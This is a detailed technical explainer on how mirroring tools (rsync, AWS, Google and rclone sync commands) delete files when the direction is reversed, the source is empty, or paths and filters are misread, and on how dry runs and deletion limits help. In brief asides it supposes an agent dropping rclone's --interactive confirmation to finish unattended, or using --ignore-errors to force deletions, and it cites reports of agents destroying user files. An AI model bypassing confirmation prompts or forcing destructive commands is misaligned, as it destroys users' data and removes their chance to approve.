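# Mirroring commands that delete data when run in the wrong direction or from an empty source, and whether AI agents foresee it

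## How a one-way mirror decides what to delete

A mirroring command makes one collection of files, the destination, match another, the source. People use such commands to back up laptops, publish websites and move data in and out of rented cloud storage. Four widely used ones are rsync, a free copying program; the sync command of Amazon Web Services (AWS); gsutil rsync, for Google's cloud storage; and rclone sync, which works with many storage providers. An exact match requires deleting any files in the destination that the source lacks, so someone who swaps the two can erase the data they meant to protect. So can an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and using other tools. Agents now run commands on people's own machines, so it matters whether they can foresee what a mirror will delete.

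Users run all four programs from the command line by typing a line of text that names the program, then any options, then the locations it should work on. A mirroring command reads from the source, which it leaves unchanged, and changes the destination to match. Either can be a folder on the same machine, a folder on another machine or a storage area in the cloud, and the user writes a location the same way whether it holds the original or the backup.

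A plain copy adds missing files to the destination and usually replaces files that differ, but deletes nothing. A one-way mirror does the same and also deletes anything in the destination that the source doesn't have. A two-way sync carries changes, including deletions, in both directions. Command names don't reliably indicate which of these a command does. Rclone's `sync` is a one-way mirror that deletes by default, and its developers direct users who don't want deletions to the separate `copy` command. AWS's `sync` only copies new and updated files unless the user adds an option that makes it a mirror.

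### The rule

Let S be the set of relative file paths at the source. A relative path is a file's location counted from the top folder of the collection, such as photos/beach.jpg. Let D be the same set for the destination before the run. Then:

- a plain copy leaves S ∪ D at the destination, every path that was in either place;
- a mirror leaves S, and to get there it copies S \ D (the paths only the source has) and deletes D \ S (the paths only the destination has).

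Both kinds of run compare the files in S ∩ D, the paths the two places share, and replace those that differ by the tool's own test. A file in D \ S, called an unmatched file, has no counterpart at the source and is due for deletion. In one of AWS's worked examples, a folder on the user's machine holds test.txt and test2.txt, and the storage area holds test3.txt. Mirroring the folder to the storage area uploads the first two files and deletes test3.txt.

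Files that the user excludes from the run normally drop out of both sets, so the tool neither copies nor deletes them. The tool matches files by path, so unless the user asks it to track renames, it treats a file renamed at the source as one new file and one unmatched file. The run then lists a deletion although no content is lost. The basic rule also doesn't take dates into account, so a file at the destination can count as unmatched even if somebody saved it a minute ago.

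### One laptop and one backup

Suppose a laptop holds 1,000 files and its backup holds 900. They have 880 paths in common. Of the files at those paths, 60 are newer on the laptop because the owner has edited them since the last backup, and the other 820 are identical. Another 120 files are only on the laptop, and 20 are only on the backup.

| Run | Files copied | Files replaced | Files deleted | Files at the destination afterwards |
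|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copy, laptop to backup | 120 | 60 | 0 | 1,020 |
| Mirror, laptop to backup (intended) | 120 | 60 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Mirror, backup to laptop (reversed) | 20 | up to 60 | 120 | 900 |
| Mirror, empty source to backup | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

The third row is a reversed run, in which the user gave the copy they meant to keep as the destination. Swapping the two locations turns D \ S into S \ D, so the run deletes exactly the files that existed only on the laptop, which are the 120 that the owner had not yet backed up. Afterwards the two places match, but the 120 files are in neither, and 20 files that the owner had perhaps thrown away are back. Google Cloud's current manual warns that the deleting option "can delete data quickly" when the user gives the wrong combination of source and destination.

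What happens to the 60 edited files depends on the tool. By default, rsync copies any file whose size or modification time differs, regardless of which version is newer, so a reversed run overwrites the newer version with the older one. AWS's tool uploads a file if it is missing at the destination, if the sizes differ or if the source version is newer, so it does not upload an older version of the same size. A reversed run from a cloud backup would be a download, and AWS's manual gives two conflicting accounts of downloads. In a worked example, the tool downloads a same-sized file only if the cloud version is newer. According to the description of the option for exact timestamps, the default is to skip same-sized files unless the *local* version is newer. The owner's edited files are newer locally, so any whose size hasn't changed would be kept under the first account and overwritten under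 the second. Leaving deletion off protects the 120 files but not the 60 edited ones, because a reversed plain copy can overwrite those in the same way.

If the tool can read the source without error but finds no files there, S is empty, D \ S is all of D, and the backup loses all 900 files. A plain copy from the same empty folder would have changed nothing. Under the rule, the mirror has succeeded, because the destination now matches the source. The rule deletes the same files whether the owner cleared out the laptop on purpose or the files were missing for some other reason.

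### Why a mirror cannot tell new files from old ones

The trouble with the 120 files arises because a mirror compares only the present contents of the two places. If a file is in one place and absent from the other, either someone created it in the first or someone deleted it from the second, and the present contents can't show which. Balasubramaniam and Pierce (1998) call this the "insert/delete ambiguity" in *What is a File Synchronizer?* and resolve it by using a record of the past. Their synchroniser first compares each place with its state at the last synchronisation and marks the paths that may have changed. If only one side has changed, it then applies the change to the other. If both sides have changed the same path in different ways, it leaves both versions alone.

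In the laptop example, a two-way sync gives a good result whichever place the user names first. Suppose both places held the same 900 files after the last sync and nobody has touched the backup since. The record of that sync then shows that the 20 files only on the backup are ones the owner deleted from the laptop, and that the 120 files only on the laptop are new. The two-way sync deletes the 20, copies the 120 and carries over the 60 edits, so both places end with 1,000 files, as they would after the intended mirror.

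Rclone has a two-way command of this kind, which keeps the file listings from the previous run and uses them to find changes on each side. According to Rclone's *Bisync*, the longer manual for the command, the first run has no earlier listings and can only copy each side to the other, so the laptop and backup would both end up with 1,020 files. Anyone who ran it that way every time could never get rid of a file, because the next run would copy it back from the other side. On normal runs, the command also won't start if either side is unexpectedly empty. Unison, an older two-way tool, shows the user any conflicting changes and by default leaves both versions as they are. Its manual contrasts it with "uni-directional mirroring utilities" such as rsync.

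A one-way mirror keeps no record of earlier syncs, so it has no way to distinguish a file added at the destination from one deleted at the source. It treats the source as correct and deletes any file that exists only at the destination. *Data Synchronization* (2022), a theoretical paper on two-way tools, starts from the principle that every change a synchroniser makes to files must be based on something the user did.

 

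Every change a synchroniser makes to files must follow from something the user did. A reversed mirror that deletes 120 files breaks this principle for each one, because nobody had deleted them. In *aws s3 sync delete removed new files in local*, Kong described running two mirrors back to back, one in each direction, and losing a newly uploaded image.

### Why people want the deletions

A mirror deletes files even when run in the right direction. In the intended run, the backup loses 20 files that are not on the laptop either, so these may be the last copies. If the owner accidentally deleted one from the laptop last week, the mirror also deletes the backup copy they could have restored.

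People accept this because copies that never lose anything fill up with stale files. If a publisher removes a page from her website's folder and then only copies the folder to the server, the old page stays online. GitLab's bug report *Backup utility does not remove non existing items while syncing* describes a tool that deleted too little. GitLab's backup program copied a storage area to a local folder without the deleting option, then packed that copy into an archive. Files that had expired and left the storage area stayed in the local copy and ended up in the backup. An older help text for gsutil, still available on Chromium's code-review site, describes the deleting option as "very useful and commonly used" and includes a warning about reversing source and destination immediately afterward.

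### What the command text leaves open

The reversed run in the table, which mirrors the backup onto the laptop, can be the right command or a disastrous one, even though its text is the same every time. If the laptop's disk has failed and the owner has fitted a new, empty one, the command deletes nothing and restores 900 files, as the owner wants. If the laptop still has its 1,000 files and the 120 extra ones are a month's work, the command destroys that work. But if a faulty program created those 120 files and damaged the 60 changed ones, the owner may want to return the laptop to the state of the backup, which includes deleting the 120.

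The effects of other commands also depend on how and where they are run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and concluded that neither users nor agents can reliably determine what a command will do to the files, partly because the same program acts differently depending on its arguments and surroundings. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clean-up command that deletes regenerable build files in one project and source code in another. In that example, whether the deletion counts as harm depends on the task.

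A mirror is easier to predict than that clean-up command, whose effect depends on a separate file of instructions. The mirror's rule is public, so only the contents of S and D are unknown. *Caruca* (2025), which describes a system that works out what commands do by running them, uses the usual terms. Preconditions are requirements on the starting state of the files, and postconditions are the command's effects on the files when those requirements are met. A mirror's postcondition is that the destination holds S, but what is lost in reaching it depends on what was in D.

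To predict the result, an agent has to know which location the tool will treat as the source, whether deletion is on, and which folders the paths lead to. It also needs either the file lists from both places or a dry run, which lists what a command would copy and delete without doing it. Rclone can write a report with one symbol per file. For the intended run, it would mark 120 files as only at the source and 20 as only at the destination. For the reversed run, it would mark 20 as only at the source and 120 as only at the destination. Both reports would be accurate, but neither would show which run is correct, because that depends on knowing that the laptop has the work the owner wants to keep.

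An agent can often infer that fact. The owner may have asked for "a backup of my laptop", and the 60 differing files are all newer on the laptop, which suggests people work there. But in the case of the faulty program, the newest files are the damaged ones, so the dates would mislead the agent and it would have to ask.

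## What the manuals say about argument order, paths and deletion

All four tools take the source first and the destination second. *rsync(1)*, the manual for rsync 3.5.2 (November 2026) as distributed by Arch Linux, a version of Linux, says that a command can list several sources and that the last location is the destination. So if someone lists two folders to back up and forgets to add the backup location, rsync copies the first folder to the second. The same can happen with a wildcard pattern such as `photos*`. The shell, the program that reads the typed line, replaces the pattern with every matching name before rsync starts, so if no destination follows the pattern, the last matching name becomes the destination.

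AWS's tool can copy between a local folder and a bucket (a top-level storage area in a cloud service) in either direction, or between two buckets. The source always comes first in the command. But in four of the eight worked examples in the manual, AWS's description of the transfer seems to reverse the direction. One of the four is the example with deletion. AWS describes it as syncing the bucket to the local folder, but the command uploads the folder to the bucket and deletes files from the bucket. A reader who built a command from that description alone might put the bucket first. With the files in the example, the tool would then download test3.txt and delete test.txt and test2.txt from the reader's own machine.

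The sentence isn't plainly wrong, because "sync A to B" can mean either copying A's files to B or bringing A into line with B. AWS uses the phrase in the first sense for its bucket-to-bucket example and in the second for the example with deletion. A user who asks an agent to sync a bucket to a folder could mean either, and the two readings require commands with the source and destination swapped. Google Cloud's wording is clearer. One example in *gcloud storage rsync* shows how to make a local folder "the same as the contents of" a bucket, so the reader knows that the folder will change.

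### Turning deletion on

By default, rsync does not delete files. The `--delete` option turns deletion on, but it works only with an option that makes rsync go through folders, such as `-r` or the popular bundle `-a`. The options `--delete-before`, `--delete-during` (or `--del` for short), `--delete-delay` and `--delete-after` also turn deletion on, and they set when it happens. `--delete-excluded` turns deletion on too, and also removes files that the user has excluded from the copy.

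AWS's tool also leaves deletion off by default, and its option is also called `--delete`. Google's older tool, gsutil, deletes if the user adds `-d`. Google Cloud's *Transition from gsutil to gcloud storage* recommends the newer gcloud program, where the same option is `--delete-unmatched-destination-objects`. That name is much harder to overlook in a command than `-d`. Both Google tools go into subfolders only if the user also adds `-r`, which can be written as `--recursive` in gcloud.

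Rclone's `sync` needs no option at all, so only the second of these two commands deletes.

```
aws s3 sync photos s3://backup
rclone sync photos remote:backup
```

The second line doesn't mention deletion. In *Question regarding sync from local folder to google cloud bucket*, a thread on rclone's forum, someone already using `rclone sync` asked whether it deleted files without a delete flag, which seemed to them "the opposite of rsync". They were told that it does.

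Someone who screens an agent's commands by searching for the word "delete" would catch AWS's option and Google's new one, but miss `rclone sync`, `gsutil rsync -d` and `rsync --del`.

Single-letter options also differ between tools. In gsutil, `-d` turns on deletion. In rsync, it copies folders without going into their subfolders, and in rclone it only affects how reports show folder names. In rsync and rclone, `-n` starts a dry run, but in gcloud it starts a real run that doesn't overwrite existing files.

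The manuals also differ in how strongly they warn users. The rsync manual says `--delete` "can be dangerous if used incorrectly!" and recommends a dry run, but doesn't mention direction. The AWS manual describes its option in two sentences and gives no warning. The rclone manual cautions that `sync` "can cause data loss", and its worked example includes `--interactive`, which makes the program ask before it changes anything. An agent that copies the example will also be asked to confirm, although an agent running unattended may have to drop the option to finish the job.

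Only Google links the danger to direction, in its note about the wrong combination of source and destination. The gsutil help text, which GitLab quotes in its bug report, has nearly the same note and refers readers to a section headed "BE CAREFUL WHEN USING -d OPTION!". The gcloud manual keeps the note but has no such section. Neither version explains what the wrong combination does. A Google Cloud textbook from Packt explains that a user who reverses the two locations with `-d` permanently loses all their updates unless they have archiving turned on, and that an empty source empties the destination.

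### Which version of an edited file survives

In the laptop example, a reversed run put 60 edited files at risk as well as the 120 new ones. Whether the edited files are overwritten depends on how each tool decides that a file has changed and on the options that alter that test.

By default, rsync overwrites newer files with older ones, but `--update` makes it skip files that are newer at the destination. In a reversed run, this would save the 60 edited files but none of the 120 new ones. The manual calls `--update` a transfer rule, which means it decides only which files to copy and has no effect on deletion.

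Rsync's default test for changed files relies on each copy having the same modification time as its original, but rsync preserves modification times only if the user adds `-t` or `-a`. Without either, the next run treats every file as changed. A dry run of the laptop backup would then list all 880 shared files as updates, making it harder to spot the 60 that somebody edited.

A reversed run of AWS's tool overwrites any edited file whose size has changed. For downloads of same-sized files, AWS gives the two conflicting accounts described earlier. With `--exact-timestamps`, a download replaces a same-sized local file whenever the times differ, even if the local file is newer, so a reversed run can overwrite newer edits. With `--no-overwrite`, the tool transfers only files that the destination doesn't have.

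Google's two tools use different tests for whether a file has changed. According to the transition guide, gsutil treats a file as unchanged if its size and modification time both match. It compares checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents, only if a time is missing or the user adds `-c`. The newer tool also checks size and time first, but if the sizes match and the times differ or are missing, it compares checksums.

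Google's other pages give different rules for when the newer tool compares checksums. According to the command's own manual, it normally does so only when modification times aren't available. According to Google Cloud's *data validation*, it also does so for transfers between two buckets that both hold a checksum for the file. The disagreement affects files whose dates have changed but whose contents haven't. It doesn't affect the 60 edited files, because their contents differ. A reversed run overwrites them unless the user adds `--skip-if-dest-has-newer-mtime`.

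Rclone compares files by size and modification time, or by MD5 checksum. By default, it also replaces newer files with older ones. Its `--update` option works like rsync's. The stricter `--immutable` option makes the run fail if an existing file has changed.

The command line doesn't always show which test the tool will use to compare files. Rsync reads a settings file in which the user can redefine `-a`, for example to make it compare times more finely. According to rclone's *Usage*, users can also put an option such as `--checksum` in the configuration of a storage account, and rclone then applies it as if they had typed it. An agent that reads only the command would miss both settings.

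### How a slash changes the deletions

The choice of folder to compare can matter even more than the change test. Suppose Ana's laptop has a folder called photos, with beach.jpg and lake.jpg in it. Her backup disk holds photos/beach.jpg, photos/old.jpg and letters/mum.txt. She could run either of these commands, which differ by one slash:

```
rsync -a --delete /home/ana/photos  /backup
rsync -a --delete /home/ana/photos/ /backup
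```

Without a slash at the end of the source, rsync copies the folder itself. The first command therefore compares the laptop's photos folder with /backup/photos, adds lake.jpg and deletes old.jpg. A slash at the end means "the contents of this folder", so the second command compares those contents with everything in /backup. The laptop's photos folder has no subfolder called photos or letters, so rsync deletes both from the backup, along with the three files in them, including Ana's letters. It then puts beach.jpg and lake.jpg at the top level of the disk.

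The same mistake could do far more damage in a restore. If Ana copied /backup/photos/ to /home/ana with the trailing slash and `--delete`, her home folder would then contain only photos.

Leaving out a slash is usually less harmful. If Ana gave /backup/photos as the destination and forgot the slash on the source, rsync would make a second copy at /backup/photos/photos and delete nothing. Writing /home/ana/photos/* as the source also prevents deletions at the top level, because the shell turns the pattern into a list of individual files and rsync never receives the folder itself. In that case, old.jpg stays in the backup.

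The other three tools always mirror the contents of a folder. Rclone's developers state this as a rule, and Google's examples are worded the same way. zzz.buzz's *Inconsistent Behaviors among cp, rsync, and Others* has worked examples for AWS's tool in which a folder produces the same result with or without the slash. This creates a trap for anyone who translates a backup script from rsync. Ana's first command is safe for her letters, but the closest match in rclone is the following:

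```
rclone sync /home/ana/photos remote:backup
```

If the storage account holds the same files as her disk, this deletes the letters, as her second command did. To keep the deletions inside the photos folder, she has to write the destination as `remote:backup/photos`.

Testing with a plain copy doesn't always show where a mirror will put files. In zzz.buzz's examples, `gsutil cp` placed a folder's files one level deeper when the destination folder already existed.

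### Where a path leads

Each file in a cloud bucket has one long name, and what looks like a folder is just a prefix, the first part of that name. In AWS's example, the tool deletes files under the prefix the user gives if they have no match in the source. If a website's files are in `s3://backup/site` and the user types `s3://backup`, mirroring the website's folder would compare it with the whole bucket and delete everything else stored there.

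A path's prefix determines whether it refers to a cloud location. In Google's tools the prefix is `gs://`, and a path without it refers to a local folder. Packt's textbook gives a command for syncing two buckets, but the second bucket's name is printed without the prefix, so the command would copy the first bucket to a folder on the user's machine. With `-d` added, it would also delete any files at the top level of that folder that aren't in the first bucket.

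In rclone, a colon separates the name of a storage account from the path within it. Users set these names in a configuration file, so the same name can lead to different places on different machines. On Windows, rclone treats a single letter before a colon as a disk drive, so `C:` would mean the C drive even if an account were named C. A slash after the colon usually makes no difference, but with a few kinds of storage, including SFTP servers, `remote:backup` starts from the user's home folder and `remote:/backup` starts from the top of the file system.

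Relative paths depend on the working directory, the folder in which the shell is currently operating. A single dot stands for that folder. AWS's deletion example and rsync's daily backup example both use a dot as the source, so the same command has a different source in each folder where it runs. If an agent moved to another folder earlier in its work and then ran AWS's command, the tool would upload the wrong files and delete files that should have been kept.

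Symbolic links, small files that point to another file or folder, can also change what a mirror deletes. Suppose Ana runs out of space, moves her photos to an external drive and leaves a link called photos in their old place. With `-a`, rsync copies the link itself. If deletion is on, it also removes whatever already occupies the link's path at the destination, even a folder full of files. Her next backup would replace the backed-up photos with a link, leaving the only copies on the external drive.

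gsutil follows symbolic links by default and uploads the files they point to, but the tool Google replaced it with ignores links to files. After a team switches, its bucket could therefore hold files that gsutil uploaded through links and that the newer tool doesn't find at the source. A mirror deletes unmatched files, so these would be deleted unless the newer tool treats ignored links like excluded files. Google's two pages don't cover whether it does. Adding `--no-ignore-symlinks` restores the old behaviour.

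### Filters that protect files and filters that don't

People use filters to keep some files, such as private notes or large videos, out of a mirror. In rsync, an exclusion can have two effects. Hiding keeps a file off the source's list, so rsync doesn't copy it. Protecting prevents rsync from deleting a matching file at the destination. An ordinary `--exclude` does both, so excluded files at the destination survive.

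With `--delete-excluded`, rsync still hides the excluded files but no longer protects them, so it deletes them from the destination. Users can also write the two rules separately, with `H` for hide and `P` for protect. A `P` rule still applies even with `--delete-excluded`.

In a reversed run, `--delete-excluded` can delete the only copy of a file. Suppose Ana leaves her videos out of the backup because they are too big. If she reverses the run with the same exclusion, rsync keeps the videos on her laptop by default, but deletes them if she adds `--delete-excluded`.

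The trailing slash affects rsync's filters as well. According to the manual, these two commands make the same copy:

```
rsync -av /src/foo  /dest
rsync -av /src/foo/ /dest/foo
```

But a filter pattern that begins with a slash is matched from the top of the transfer, and the two commands start the transfer at different levels. Suppose the destination has a folder `/dest/foo/archive` that isn't at the source, and the user excludes `/foo/archive` to protect it. This works with the first command, but in the second the same folder counts as `/archive`, so the pattern doesn't match it and `--delete` removes it. An agent that rewrote the first command as the second to tidy it could cause this without changing the filter.

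An option with the same name can protect files from deletion in one tool but not in another. In both rsync and rclone, `--max-size` skips files above a given size. Rsync treats it as a transfer rule, and its developers note that it doesn't stop rsync from deleting large files at the destination. Rclone treats it as a filter. Its *Filtering, includes and excludes* page explains that filters determine which files a command applies to, and that `sync` doesn't delete excluded files unless the user adds `--delete-excluded`.

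Rclone accepts filter patterns only as options. A pattern typed into a path, such as `remote:dir*.jpg`, doesn't filter anything. Rclone's developers suggest trying filters out with `rclone ls`, which only lists files.

AWS's tool spares excluded files and has no option to delete them. Its `--include` option is easy to misread, because it only cancels an exclusion. Someone who wants to mirror just their photos might run this:

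```
aws s3 sync . s3://backup --delete --include "*.jpg"
```

Without an `--exclude` to override, `--include` has no effect, and the tool copies and deletes files of every type. `--include` on its own has no effect in rsync either.

Google's newer tool reads its `--exclude` patterns as regular expressions, in which some familiar symbols have different meanings. The wildcard `photo*.jpg` would match photo12.jpg, but as a regular expression it means "phot", then any number of o's, then any one character, then "jpg". That matches photo.jpg but not photo12.jpg, so the filter wouldn't protect the second file. Google describes matching files as excluded "from rsync", which would naturally cover deletion as well as copying, but its manual doesn't say so explicitly, as the other three do.

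### A filter that stopped working on a Mac

Someone who reads the manual correctly can still mispredict what a command will do if the machine runs a different program under the same name. In *Build & Release #1*, 7onic describes a project with a private version and a public one. The developer used rsync to mirror selected folders from the private version to the public one. The public version had its own .git folder, a hidden folder where the program Git records a project's history, and this folder had to survive each run. The script therefore included a protect rule, `--filter='P .git'`, alongside `--delete-excluded`.

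This combination is sound under rsync's rules, and it had worked for weeks. On April 8 the script ran with the same options and its output looked normal, but the public version's .git folder was gone. 7onic traced the loss to a macOS update that had replaced the usual rsync with openrsync, a separate program that handled the protect rule differently.

That diagnosis rests on one incident, and 7onic doesn't report running the same command under both programs. A copy of a macOS manual page, *rsync(1)*, confirms that Apple has supplied both. It describes a setting, `CHOSEN_RSYNC`, that selects one of them for a single run. On a Mac with both programs, a user could test the diagnosis by mirroring scratch folders with each.

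The deletion itself did limited damage, because GitHub, which hosted the project, still had the public history. The repairs caused more trouble. 7onic removed the protect rule, and the next run copied the private version's .git folder into the public one. A test change then went to the private project by mistake. A later Git merge, not rsync, deleted 321 files before 7onic rolled the project back. The episode took four hours. The script now moves .git out of the destination before rsync starts and puts it back afterwards, so its safety no longer depends on how either program handles a protect rule.

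An agent that had read rsync's manual closely would have predicted that `.git` would survive. To avoid the mistake, it would have had to check which program `rsync` ran on that machine, for example with `rsync --version`.

### The four tools side by side

| Tool | Command for a one-way mirror | Deletion by default | Default test for a changed file | Excluded files at the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
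| rsync | `rsync -a --delete SOURCE DESTINATION` | Off | Size or modification time differs | Kept, unless the user adds `--delete-excluded` |
| AWS | `aws s3 sync SOURCE DESTINATION --delete` | Off | Size differs or source is newer; accounts of downloads conflict | Kept |
| Google | `gsutil rsync -r -d SOURCE DESTINATION`, or `gcloud storage rsync SOURCE DESTINATION --recursive --delete-unmatched-destination-objects` | Off | Size or modification time differs; gcloud also compares checksums in some cases | Left out of the run; gcloud's manual doesn't mention deletion specifically |
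| rclone | `rclone sync SOURCE DESTINATION` | On | Size and modification time, or MD5 checksum | Kept, unless the user adds `--delete-excluded` |

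## Empty sources, previews and deletion limits

A mirroring tool needs a list of the files at the source before it can delete anything at the destination. If it can't read the source, perhaps because of a loose cable, the list is unreliable and every file at the destination could look unmatched. Rsync and rclone normally hold back deletions after a read error, but not when they read the source successfully and find it empty. This is reasonable, because the owner may have cleared out the folder on purpose, but several common faults also leave an empty folder and no error.

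### What the tools do after a read error

If rsync detects an input/output error at the source, it turns deletion off. According to Arch Linux's copy of the manual, this keeps a temporary fault, such as a problem with a network drive, from causing "a massive deletion of files". A missing source normally counts as an error too.

The protection can come too late because, by default, rsync works through the source one folder at a time and deletes unmatched files as it goes. If it hits an error in the last folder, it may already have deleted files elsewhere. With `--delete-before` or `--delete-after`, it scans the whole source first, so it should find an unreadable folder before it deletes anything.

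Rclone's `sync` is stricter and, according to its manual, deletes nothing at the destination if there were "any errors at any point". By default it deletes files only after it has copied everything, so even a late error can prevent deletions. Rclone then logs "not deleting files as there were IO errors".

But rclone also retries a failed sync (`--retries` defaults to 3), and the manual doesn't make clear whether an error in one attempt still blocks deletions in the next. This could matter if a failing disk dropped out between attempts and left an empty folder. Adding `--retries 1` turns the retries off.

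In both rsync and rclone, `--ignore-errors` allows deletions despite I/O errors. Suppose 200 of the laptop's files are in a folder called letters that rsync can't open. Normally rsync keeps the backup copies. With `--ignore-errors`, it works from an incomplete list of source files, so it treats the backed-up letters as unmatched and deletes them. An agent that has to make two folders match could easily mistake this option for the fix when rclone refuses to delete. Rsync also has `--delete-missing-args`, which deletes the corresponding destination file when the user names a source file that rsync can't find.

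AWS's manual doesn't cover what happens to deletions when the tool can't read part of the source. Google Cloud's gcloud tool has a `--continue-on-error` option that completes the remaining operations after a failure, but its manual doesn't specify whether those include deletions. An agent using either tool therefore has no documented basis for expecting a read error to prevent deletions at the destination. Google's older tool, gsutil, stops if it hits an error while going through a local folder.

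### How an unmounted disk passes as an empty source

On Linux, mounting an external disk makes its files appear in a folder, such as /mnt/photos. The folder itself is on the machine's main disk, so if the machine restarts and the external disk doesn't mount, the folder is still there but usually empty.

Suppose Ana keeps 900 photos on such a disk and backs them up every night with this command:

```
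rsync -a --delete /mnt/photos/ /backup/photos/
```

One night the disk isn't mounted. The run then goes as follows:

1. Rsync looks for /mnt/photos and finds it, because the folder exists on the main disk.
2. It lists the folder's contents. The listing succeeds, so deletion stays on.
3. The list has no files in it, so S is empty.
4. Rsync compares this list with /backup/photos. None of the 900 photos there has a counterpart, so all of them are unmatched.
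5. It deletes all 900.
6. It finishes with exit code 0, the number that tells a script or an agent that a command succeeded.

If the disk had been mounted but failing, rsync would probably have hit a read error at step 2 and kept the photos. Some systems also avoid the problem by removing the source path when the disk goes away, because rsync treats a missing source as an error. Linux desktops often remove the folder for disks they mount automatically, and Windows removes the drive letter.

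How bad the loss is depends on why the disk was absent. If it was only unmounted, Ana can mount it and rerun the command, and rsync will copy her photos back to the backup. If the disk has died, the command deleted the only other copies.

A restore can go wrong in the same way. If Ana mirrors her backup disk onto her laptop while the disk is unmounted, the command deletes everything in the laptop folder, including any work she hadn't backed up.

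Rclone also reports success after such a run, because nothing failed. With the `--error-on-no-transfer` option, rclone returns exit code 9 if it copied no files, so a script could detect the run. But the deletions have already happened by then, and rclone returns the same code on any day when Ana has no new photos.

Website scripts are exposed to a similar fault. Many build programs, which generate a site's pages, start by clearing the output folder. A script might contain these two lines:

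```
npm run build
aws s3 sync dist s3://site --delete
```

By default, a shell script continues to the next line after a command fails. If the build clears the folder `dist` and then crashes, the mirroring command still runs. Because `dist` exists but is empty, the command deletes the whole website. Joining the two commands with `&&` prevents this by running the second only if the first succeeds, but it doesn't help when the build exits successfully without producing any pages.

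A cloud storage service normally returns an empty list instead of an error when a request contains a misspelt prefix, so a typing mistake can look like an empty source. A tool can add a check for this, but AWS's manual doesn't mention one. An agent that downloads `s3://backup/phtos` to a local photos folder with `--delete` could therefore empty the local folder.

None of the four tools' manuals warns about empty sources where it describes deletion. Packt's textbook gives that warning for gsutil, and *How Sync Can Delete Your Files* gives it for rclone. The latter is by Tayson, an engineer at RcloneView, which makes a graphical interface for rclone.

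Rclone users discussed the problem in the forum thread *What happens if drive fails before/during sync?* One suggestion was to run only `copy` automatically and to run `sync` by hand from time to time. Another was to have the script look for a known file and stop if it isn't there. Ana could put a file called .original on her photo disk and use this command:

```
test -f /mnt/photos/.original && rsync -a --delete --exclude=/.original /mnt/photos/ /backup/photos/
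```

If the disk is unmounted, the marker test fails and rsync never starts. One user in the thread excluded the marker from the transfer, which keeps it out of the backup. A script that checks its intended source for the marker would then also stop a reversed run. The same user was unsure what would happen if the drive failed partway through. By then the marker test has already passed, and only the rules on read errors can help.

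### Reading a dry run

A dry run would have shown Ana the problem before she lost anything. *Prevent Cross-Cloud Sync Data Loss with rclone on Linux* (Bertram, 2026) opens with someone who syncs two buckets and returns from lunch to find that the sync had deleted 1,800 files that never existed at the source. The tutorial includes a local setup where readers can practice and watch rclone delete files, and it does a dry run before the first sync to Microsoft's cloud storage.

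The preview option is `--dry-run` in rsync, rclone and gcloud, and `--dryrun` in AWS's tool. rsync's option usually prints nothing unless the user adds `-v`, which lists file names, or `-i`, which also describes each change. An agent that ran `rsync -an --delete` and saw no output could wrongly conclude that there was nothing to delete. AWS's `--quiet` option also hides the list. In gsutil, `-n` also means a dry run, so people moving to gcloud could type it there and start a real run. Nothing in gcloud's manual suggests that this run would spare unmatched files.

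Suppose Ana's laptop has beach.jpg, which she has just edited, and a new photo, lake.jpg. Her backup has the earlier beach.jpg and a photo she threw away, old.jpg. Rsync's preview of the intended run would look like this:

```
*deleting   old.jpg
>f.st...... beach.jpg
>f+++++++++ lake.jpg
```

The first line marks a deletion. In the other two, `f` means an ordinary file and the plus signs mean that it is new at the destination. The letters `s` and `t` mean that the size and modification time differ. With the two locations swapped, the preview becomes:

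```
*deleting   lake.jpg
>f.st...... beach.jpg
>f+++++++++ old.jpg
```

The two names have changed places, but the line for beach.jpg is identical. The `t` shows that the times differ but not which version is newer, so the line doesn't show that rsync is about to replace Ana's edits. The lines also don't show which folder will change. If one of the folders is on another machine, the arrow shows the direction, with `<` for a file going to that machine and `>` for one coming from it. Both previews above use `>` because both folders are on the same machine.

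The direction is easier to check in AWS's output. In AWS's example with deletion, the lines for the two copied files begin with `upload:`, and the deleted file is listed by its full address, `s3://amzn-s3-demo-bucket/test3.txt`. A reversed run would show one `download:` line and two delete lines naming files on the user's machine. These differences don't help when syncing two buckets, because AWS's tool copies in either direction and only the bucket names distinguish source from destination.

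Rclone's dry run prints "Skipped delete as --dry-run is set" for each unmatched file. This means that a real run would delete the file, though a hurried reader could think that rclone will leave it alone. The `--missing-on-src` option writes just the names of the unmatched files to a separate list. Another option, `--dest-after`, lists everything that should be at the destination after the run, so the list would be empty if the source were empty.

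In the laptop example, the intended run adds 120 files and deletes 20, while the reversed run adds 20 and deletes 120. A backup usually lags behind the laptop, so a preview with far more deletions than additions is a warning sign, though a correct run after a big clear-out would have the same pattern. A better check is to look up a few of the files marked for deletion. In a reversed run they will include recent work, whereas in the intended run they should be files the owner remembers removing. The delete lines don't include dates, so an agent has to check them on the files at the destination, for example with `ls -l`.

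When the source is empty, the preview lists 900 deletions and no copies. An ordinary tidy-up can also produce only deletions, so the important figure is the share of the destination's files that would be deleted. Rsync's `--stats` option adds a count of deleted files, which is easier to check than 900 lines of names.

### Changes between the preview and the run

Rsync's developers intend the `-i` output of a dry run to match that of the real run exactly. They regard any difference as a bug unless a system call failed or the files changed between the two runs. The real run makes its own lists from scratch, without using the preview.

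Ana could preview her backup in the evening, see one deletion and leave the real run for the night. If the machine restarts before then without mounting her photo disk, the same command deletes 900 files. Someone could also save a new file at the destination after the preview, and the real run would delete it. Files can change in the same way if an agent shows its user a preview and then waits an hour for approval.

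The command can also change between the preview and the real run. Someone has to remove `-n`, and could drop a slash or a filter while editing, or run the new line from a different folder. Running the preview immediately before the real command, from the same folder, reduces these risks but can't remove them.

### What a deletion limit does

Rsync and rclone can both cap the number of deletions with `--max-delete`. The option is off by default in both, and the tools behave differently when a run reaches the limit.

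With `--max-delete=50`, rsync deletes up to 50 files or folders, skips all further deletions and carries on copying. At the end it prints a warning with the number of deletions it skipped and normally returns exit code 25. Rclone stops the whole run with a fatal error when it reaches its limit. Its manual implies that files deleted before that point are gone. Neither manual describes a check that counts all the unmatched files first and refuses to start if there are too many.

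Suppose the source is empty, the destination has 900 files in a single folder, and the limit is 50:

| | rsync | rclone |
|---|---|---|
| Files deleted | 50 | Up to 50 |
| Files left | 850 | At least 850 |
| At the limit | Skips the other 850 deletions and finishes the run | Stops with a fatal error |
| Exit code | 25 | 7, the code for fatal errors |

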